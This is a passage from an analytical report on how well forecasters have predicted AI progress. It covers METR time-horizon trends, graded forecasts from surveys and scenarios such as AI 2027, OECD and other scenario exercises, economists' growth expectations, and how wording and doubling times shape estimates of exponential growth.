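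Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, so the gap was widening. This would matter more for the growth rate, because if it continued for a year or two, METR's doubling time would be a poor guide to real work. But four months is only slightly more than one doubling at METR's pace. Staff also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, and OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If a two-hour task in October was harder than a two-hour task in June, the measured horizon would understate the improvement.

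### Work that needs judgement

METR has found a similar weakness in its own tests. In its earlier work, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer checked it. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

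These results also measure current performance. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels, so a low score now is compatible with fast growth. The two November tests are single measurements, so they can't show how quickly judgement is improving.

AI agents' poor judgement could still slow growth later. If agents can run a hundred experiments but people have to decide which are worth running, extra AI labour adds less and less to total research effort, which weakens the second link in Davidson's loop. To find out whether this is happening, METR would need to repeat its judgement tests on later models and compare the rate of improvement with the rate on tasks that a computer can score.

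## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests and how much AI companies would earn. They have also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and some of the best-known predictions by company leaders did not come true by the dates given. Only a small share of these errors clearly come from exponential growth bias. More often, forecasters assumed the wrong growth rate or misjudged how capable a system would need to be to do a given task.

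### Forecasts for one year ahead

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. The respondents expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the results.

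| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
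| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low. Some of the people who guessed low on Cybench hadn't looked at the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

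The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the final result partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% too high, so the two errors roughly cancelled out in the overall median.

A little over a third of respondents also gave 80% prediction intervals. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 77% over the seven questions. Such intervals usually contain the outcome far less often. But everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so these results test calibration on only seven events.

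### The revenue forecast

The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave $4.7 billion as the starting value, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year. Tripling the corrected baseline gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.75-fold, to $30.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated baseline. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.36 because of the baseline and by a factor of 1.4 because of the growth rate. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole error.

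This looks like a rate error, since multiplying by three once leaves little room for a mistake in compounding, but the forecast alone wouldn't show that. Revenue that grows 4.75-fold in a year grows about 13.9% a month. In Levy and Tasoff's model, someone who knew that monthly rate but had an α of 0.5, close to the American median, would expect 3.1-fold growth over 12 months and forecast $19.6 billion. Someone who compounds perfectly but believes that revenue triples every year would forecast almost the same amount. Only the written explanations distinguish the two, and just 33 people gave one.

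Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar error. In her review of her predictions for Planned Obsolescence, she reports forecasting $17 billion by multiplying the survey's outdated baseline. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase.

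The respondents who underestimated revenue also overestimated public concern about technology, by a factor of about three. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. A general tendency to underestimate growth can't explain both errors. Epoch AI suspects that people picked a small round number.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

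Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions about politics and world events. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Four of the questions that have since resolved were about AI. Three concerned scores on language and mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth concerned the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

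Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend.

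*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores the forecasts of several groups, as well as Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

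| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
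| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the median respondent to the AI Digest survey correctly predicted that 40% would be reached a year before Todd's date. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends a lot on which forecasters are considered. People who follow AI news closely enough to fill in a survey about it did much better on this question than a panel recruited for expertise or general forecasting skill.

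Todd's choice of questions limits what we can conclude from the scores. Most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly for all the leading companies at once, so they are not independent tests. Scoring forecasts for December 2026 in October also favours his conclusion, because a forecast that was too low can be marked wrong as soon as the actual figure passes it, while one that was too high can't be marked wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it could not yet be scored in October.

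### Why going from 2% to 4% can be a big step

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his low forecasts is that he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who counts percentage points sees the first rise as a gain of two points, and expects the same step from 10% to reach only 12%.

A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it can't go above 100%. A common way to allow for this is to use the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the odds double in each period and the score starts at 2%, it goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. Progress looks negligible at first and sudden in the middle, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

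This is the clearest case of exponential growth bias in the record, because Todd describes treating a multiplying quantity as one that grows by addition. Understanding the scale would have helped, but the forecast also depended on the period used to measure the growth rate. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40% in about a year, which is five doublings of the odds. Nine more months at that rate gives about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But most of the year's gain came at once, with o3. Someone who also compounded correctly but measured the trend from o3's 24% would find only one doubling in the following year and would forecast about 54%.

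Todd's other reason is a rate error of this kind. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Averaging two plausible trends is reasonable, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Todd reports correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards.

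Cotra's forecast of time horizons failed in the same way, and much faster. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised her median to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, roughly what a four-month doubling time would give. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

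Faster exponential growth alone would not be enough to reach the new guess. If the February estimate of 12 hours was accurate and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, they would reach 80 to 100 hours by the end of December. Cotra argues that very long projects may be easier for AI than their length suggests, because people can split them into shorter pieces. A six-month software project, for example, might consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, the horizon would grow super-exponentially even if the underlying ability didn't.

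### A Millennium problem 28 years early

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these in 2000. According to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the solution, but Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

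Other forecasters were only slightly closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

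The 2054 date is less precise than it looks. In earlier surveys in the same series, researchers gave a few pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. A median of 2054 also leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so one early success can't show that the researchers were miscalibrated, although a gap of 28 years suggests that most of them had not expected it nearly so early.

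Exponential growth bias does not explain this miss well. Nobody had a curve of mathematical ability that showed the level needed for Navier–Stokes, so there was no growth rate to compound. Forecasters had to guess that level, and they guessed too high. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI and mathematical discovery, reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved 10 of 49 open research problems in a FrontierMath collection, five of them with human help. That is about 20%, compared with 94% on FrontierMath problems with known answers. AI had solved one of the three open problems classed as breakthroughs but only two of the 18 classed as solid results, so the solved problems weren't simply the least important ones. A forecaster could have been right that original research is harder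 for AI and still have missed the date of a famous proof by decades.

### People who expected acceleration

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When they published it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, so actual progress should be slower than the scenario more often than not.

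The AI 2027 scenario somewhat overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. That figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them are about computing power. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which the AI Digest respondents had overestimated.

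Even this scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026. It projected $38 billion a year, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The *AI 2027* team later underestimated the speed-up it had been warning about. By August 2026 it was forecasting with a mathematical model in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast as otherwise. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. That was five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted, although benchmark scores and other measures had been progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted.

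A single surprise doesn't prove the model wrong, and the 1.7 is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.23. Lifland and colleagues still treat the result as a failure of the model. They tried several explanations but reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research during 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence of whether automated researchers could master fields where data is slow to collect.

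The model's error can't be exponential growth bias, because a computer did the compounding. The fault is probably in its assumptions about how quickly AI would speed up research. A forecast can depend heavily on one such number. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by Cotra, which assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing power. Her figure for algorithms came mainly from a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

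### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

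The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

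These forecasts have not yet resolved. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025, but it covers only one company and a shorter period. A threefold pace would count only if it were the average over two full years starting no later than January 2027. The medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

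### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite picture from Todd's. It tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks as wrong Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

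Both accounts can be right. Bold predictions attract attention, and a collection of them will contain many that were too bold. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to 18 months.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it publishes, so its record isn't limited to the memorable ones. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These totals don't measure calibration, because a 48% hit rate would be poor for predictions made with 90% confidence but good for ones considered unlikely.

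Some forecasts that were right about AI's abilities were wrong about what people would do with them. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed a 2021 essay with its author, Kokotajlo. The essay correctly anticipated AI assistants and models that work through a problem at length before answering. But it overestimated how much AI propaganda there would be by 2026, and expected political camps to split into separate versions of the internet and new chip factories to open sooner than they did. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that the clearest miss in a 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027 was its claim that open-source models would fade. Errors like these come from misjudging governments, companies and construction schedules, so practice with compound growth would not fix them.

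### The economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Kokotajlo also predicted in a 2021 essay that AI would not be raising GDP growth in 2026.

Predicting GDP correctly takes less skill than predicting benchmarks. National output changes slowly, and in the 2022 tournament a formula that predicted no change did as well as individual forecasters. Someone who expected everything about AI to move slowly would have been right about GDP but badly wrong about FrontierMath. The correct GDP forecasts are more impressive from people who also expected rapid technical progress, as Kokotajlo and Todd both did. They had to judge that AI could improve very quickly for several years before the change showed up in national statistics.

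## How do scenario exercises define slow, moderate, fast and super-exponential futures?

A scenario exercise describes several possible futures to help people plan. Most recent exercises on AI define each future by what AI systems can do in 2030 and give no growth rate, so words such as "slow" and "continued" can mean very different amounts of growth in different exercises. The main exception is the exercise by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose fastest scenario has an explicit rule for super-exponential growth.

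### Three descriptions of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people about a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give these examples of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Nearly all of those that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
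| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

In the rapid scenario, AI could also write a book good enough for a 2025 Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. The scenarios cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

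These descriptions don't specify the path AI takes to each outcome. It could reach the rapid scenario by growing exponentially at a high rate or by accelerating late in the decade, so a forecaster who gives that scenario a 20% chance hasn't given a probability for super-exponential growth.

For software, the slow and moderate scenarios are closer together than their names suggest. Going from the slow scenario's one-day jobs to the moderate scenario's five-day jobs takes 2.3 doublings in job length. That would take 16 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or about eight months at its latest estimate of 3.6 months. The moderate scenario also requires a higher success rate, which would add some time.

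### The OECD's growth rules

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD and illustrates each with a different extrapolation of METR's time horizons. The software extrapolations start from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Scenario | Growth rule | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
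| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Only the last rule is super-exponential. Its 10% is the same figure that Lifland and Jurkovic used, and Hobbs and colleagues call it "relatively arbitrary". Nobody has measured this percentage, and it strongly affects when AI would reach the accelerated scenario's level. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that this would happen in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. These dates are all consistent with a target about 20 doublings beyond GPT-5,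 or roughly a millionfold increase.

With a first doubling of seven months, the 10% rule would give an infinite horizon after 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping every extrapolation at one month, beyond which they think the time horizon is no longer a useful measure. Their month has 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, because it includes nights and weekends. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that many hours. The "24 days" in the table is about 14 weeks of full-time work.

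The scenarios use information up to October 2025, and their software figures were soon out of date. In December 2025, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was already slightly above the level where the stalled scenario stays until 2030. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since the 12-hour estimate of February 2026, they passed the "slows" figure for 2030 in autumn 2026 and will pass the "continues" figure by the end of 2027.

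The "continues" scenario assumes the seven-month doubling time, so its growth rate is wrong if the newer estimate is right. Someone who compares new measurements with the OECD's figures might conclude that growth is accelerating even if the doubling time has stayed the same since 2024. Progress could still slow or stall from a higher level.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. They interviewed nine AI experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

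The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same four scenarios. It lists the effect of AI on AI research as one of the main gaps in the evidence, because researchers had hardly any data on whether this feedback loop speeds up progress. METR's later assessment of Anthropic provides some data, but only for one company.

### Exercises that include a take-off

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), divides AI progress into a gradual and a fast branch. On the gradual branch, progress levels off and companies turn to narrower systems for particular uses. On the fast branch, AI automates AI research, and capabilities grow rapidly towards fully autonomous agents that can do almost any kind of work. CFG combined these branches with different levels of concentration in AI development to write five scenarios, each with two endings.

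Taken literally, these definitions exclude fast growth at a steady rate. But one of the five scenarios, in which highly capable agents still need human oversight, seems to fall between the branches. CFG says the two dimensions are not precisely defined and each scenario's position is approximate.

CFG built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or less useful for policy. One question is whether AI can at least triple the overall speed of AI research. A single speed-up would not make growth super-exponential, but in the "Take-off" scenario the pace keeps rising. AI agents first triple the speed of research at the leading American and Chinese companies, and by summer 2028 both have automated nearly all of it. "Super-exponential" would be a more accurate term for the result of such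 feedback than CFG's "exponential", because AI capabilities already grow exponentially.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or "taken off". By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks if progress has slowed, matches most people at most mental tasks if it has continued, and beats experts at virtually all of them if it has taken off. The office defines taking off as rapid acceleration but gives no rate, and it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

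The office does quote past figures from METR, which imply a faster trend than the OECD's. If the time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, it grew 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. At that pace it would grow more than 200-fold in the next two years. With the OECD's doubling time of seven months it would grow 11-fold, and both rates could be called continued progress.

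*AI 2027* also depends on acceleration. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a company that automates most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise stops at "fast", but all the others include at least one future in which progress accelerates.

### Four tracks over two years

To see how far such futures diverge, suppose AI systems can complete 12-hour tasks today and their time horizon follows one of four tracks for the next 24 months.

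| Track | Growth in 24 months | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 4-fold | 6 working days |
| Doubles every 7 months | 11-fold | 3 working weeks |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 102-fold | 7 working months |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 1,380-fold | 8 working years |

The last track fits about 10.4 doublings into the 24 months, compared with 6.7 on the track above it.

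A forecaster who thinks the four tracks are equally likely might want to combine them into one number. Their arithmetic mean is about 373, but the fastest track contributes 92% of the sum, and the other three end far below the mean. The geometric mean, which averages the number of doublings instead of the multiples, is about 50 and lies at the centre of the four tracks on a logarithmic axis.

The arithmetic mean suits something that rises in proportion to the final quantity, such as an electricity bill. The geometric mean better describes a typical outcome, though none of the tracks ends near 50 either. Someone asked for a "best guess" could reasonably give either number, so a survey that doesn't specify which mean to give may record disagreement between people who expect the same thing.

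Both averages depend heavily on the probabilities assigned to the tracks and on how quickly the fastest track's doubling time shrinks. If the fastest track has a 10% chance and the others 30% each, the arithmetic mean falls to about 173 and the geometric mean to about 25. If each doubling on the fastest track takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, that track grows only 240-fold, and the arithmetic mean for equally likely tracks is 89. If each takes 15% less, the doubling times add up to exactly 24 months, and both averages are infinite. Listing the tracks with their probabilities avoids this problem.

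### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger and colleagues used the institute's three scenarios to ask how AI would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Each participant gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario.

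Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The AI expert group combines the company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
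|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical economist expects growth to rise by only about one percentage point even if machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, in 20 years at 3.5%, and in about 13 years at the 5.3% AI experts expect. These constant rates all produce ordinary exponential growth, but Karger and colleagues also review economic models in which AI automates both production and research and growth becomes super-exponential.

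The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. For 2045–2049, the economists' typical 80% interval for growth under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the measured spread. The cap was sensible, but it means the pooled results can't show how much probability people gave to explosive growth.

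Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Their method may exaggerate the disagreement about economic effects, because the rapid scenario covers everything from systems that just meet the description to systems far beyond it. Two economists who agree about economics might give different growth forecasts because they imagine different systems, and the analysis would count this as a disagreement about economics. The problem is worse for 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030 and participants had to imagine the next 20 years of progress.

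The sample was also small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. After checks, the final sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, which made little difference. This weighting can't correct for bias if people's views on AI affected their willingness to complete such a long survey.

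### Is the slow scenario slow?

The institute had used the same kind of scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November 2025, a reader of the panel's report objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. AI would have to do any well-defined task that takes a human assistant an hour, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes. Participants could not choose a future in which AI stagnated or improved only a little, so they might have taken the lowest option as the least that could reasonably happen and raised their expectations to match.

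One of the report's authors replied that the survey had asked for the best match, so a person who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. The survey had also told participants that reasonable people might disagree with its definitions and that some abilities might advance faster than others. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario.

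Both complaints have some basis, because the scenario combines abilities that are advancing at very different speeds. By February 2026, METR's estimated time horizon was already longer than the eight-hour software jobs in the slow scenario, although real freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. Household robots were much further behind, and forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect robots that could do such chores until mid-2032. Someone who agreed with both estimates would find the scenario too slow for software and too fast for robots.

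The reply shows that participants could express low expectations, but the options may still have influenced them. To find out, the institute would have to give randomly chosen groups different versions of the question, for example with and without a "progress stalls" option. The author said the panel was running framing tests.

The reader's second objection, which titotal also raised, led the institute to correct its report. Panel members had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute had reported their answers as probabilities, saying for example that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

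The probability of rapid progress is different from the share of a panel that will choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, while the most likely share is 10%. The expert could therefore answer 10% or 26% without being inconsistent, and neither answer gives readers the 20% they wanted to know.

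### How wording and the number of options change the answers

The institute had found a much larger effect of wording in 2023, when it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

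The second question changed the format and added examples, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. Percentages are awkward for very small chances, since 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, and someone who means "unlikely" may write 5%. The examples could also have pulled answers down by suggesting that very small numbers were normal. The report treats this as a special problem of measuring low probabilities, which seems fair. The 23% for rapid progress is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of thousands, but a change in wording could move it by several points.

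Wording also affects answers about dates. Karger and colleagues cite a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. In the same survey, the median date for automating all occupations was 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because some respondents may have thought that automating an occupation requires employers to adopt the technology. Respondents to the occupation question also answered questions about several specific jobs first, which may have made full automation seem harder.

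The number of options matters because people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options they see, which psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose someone privately gives the fastest future a 10% chance, but their answer is halfway between that and an even split. With two options, such as CFG's fast and gradual branches, they would say 30%. With the institute's three they would say about 22%, with the OECD's four 17.5%, and with the five British scenarios 15%.

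In the economic study, the public's answers were spread somewhat more evenly across the three options than the superforecasters' were. Partition dependence would produce this pattern if members of the public were less sure, but they may instead have expected faster progress. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone saw the same three options.

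## Do doubling times, logarithmic axes and teaching reduce the error?

People estimate exponential growth much better when they know the doubling time instead of the percentage growth rate. They do better still when asked how long growth will take rather than how large the quantity will become. Logarithmic axes mostly push forecasts up, which makes them more accurate if growth continues but less accurate if it slows. Lessons have led people to save more, but there is little evidence that they can then work out compound growth themselves.

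### Days instead of cases

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compare four versions of a question about the spread of a disease. The Swiss students who expected 15,000 cases instead of a million saw only one of these versions. Schonger and Sele recruited 459 students outside science and engineering on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the pandemic had closed Switzerland's schools and most of its shops.

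Each student saw growth either as a percentage or as the equivalent doubling time. Half estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, and the other half estimated how many days it would take to reach a million cases. The students also judged the benefit of measures such as hand-washing and social distancing, which would slow growth from 26% to 9% a day, lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

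| Growth given as | Students estimated | Median for fast growth (correct answer) | Underestimated growth | Median benefit of measures (correct answer) | Underestimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases | 15,000 (1 million) | 90% | 8,600 (985,000) | 94% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases | 256,000 (1 million) | 67% | 82,000 (985,000) | 87% |
| 26% a day | Days | 30 (30) | 42% | 60 (50) | 44% |
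| Doubling every 3 days | Days | 30 (30) | 21% | 50 (50) | 36% |

Doubling times raised the median estimate of cases 17-fold, but only to a quarter of the correct number. When students estimated days, the median was exactly right with either wording. The percentages in the table count every answer on the wrong side of the correct one, however close. Up to half of unbiased guesses would also fall on that side, so 42% does not indicate a general tendency to underestimate.

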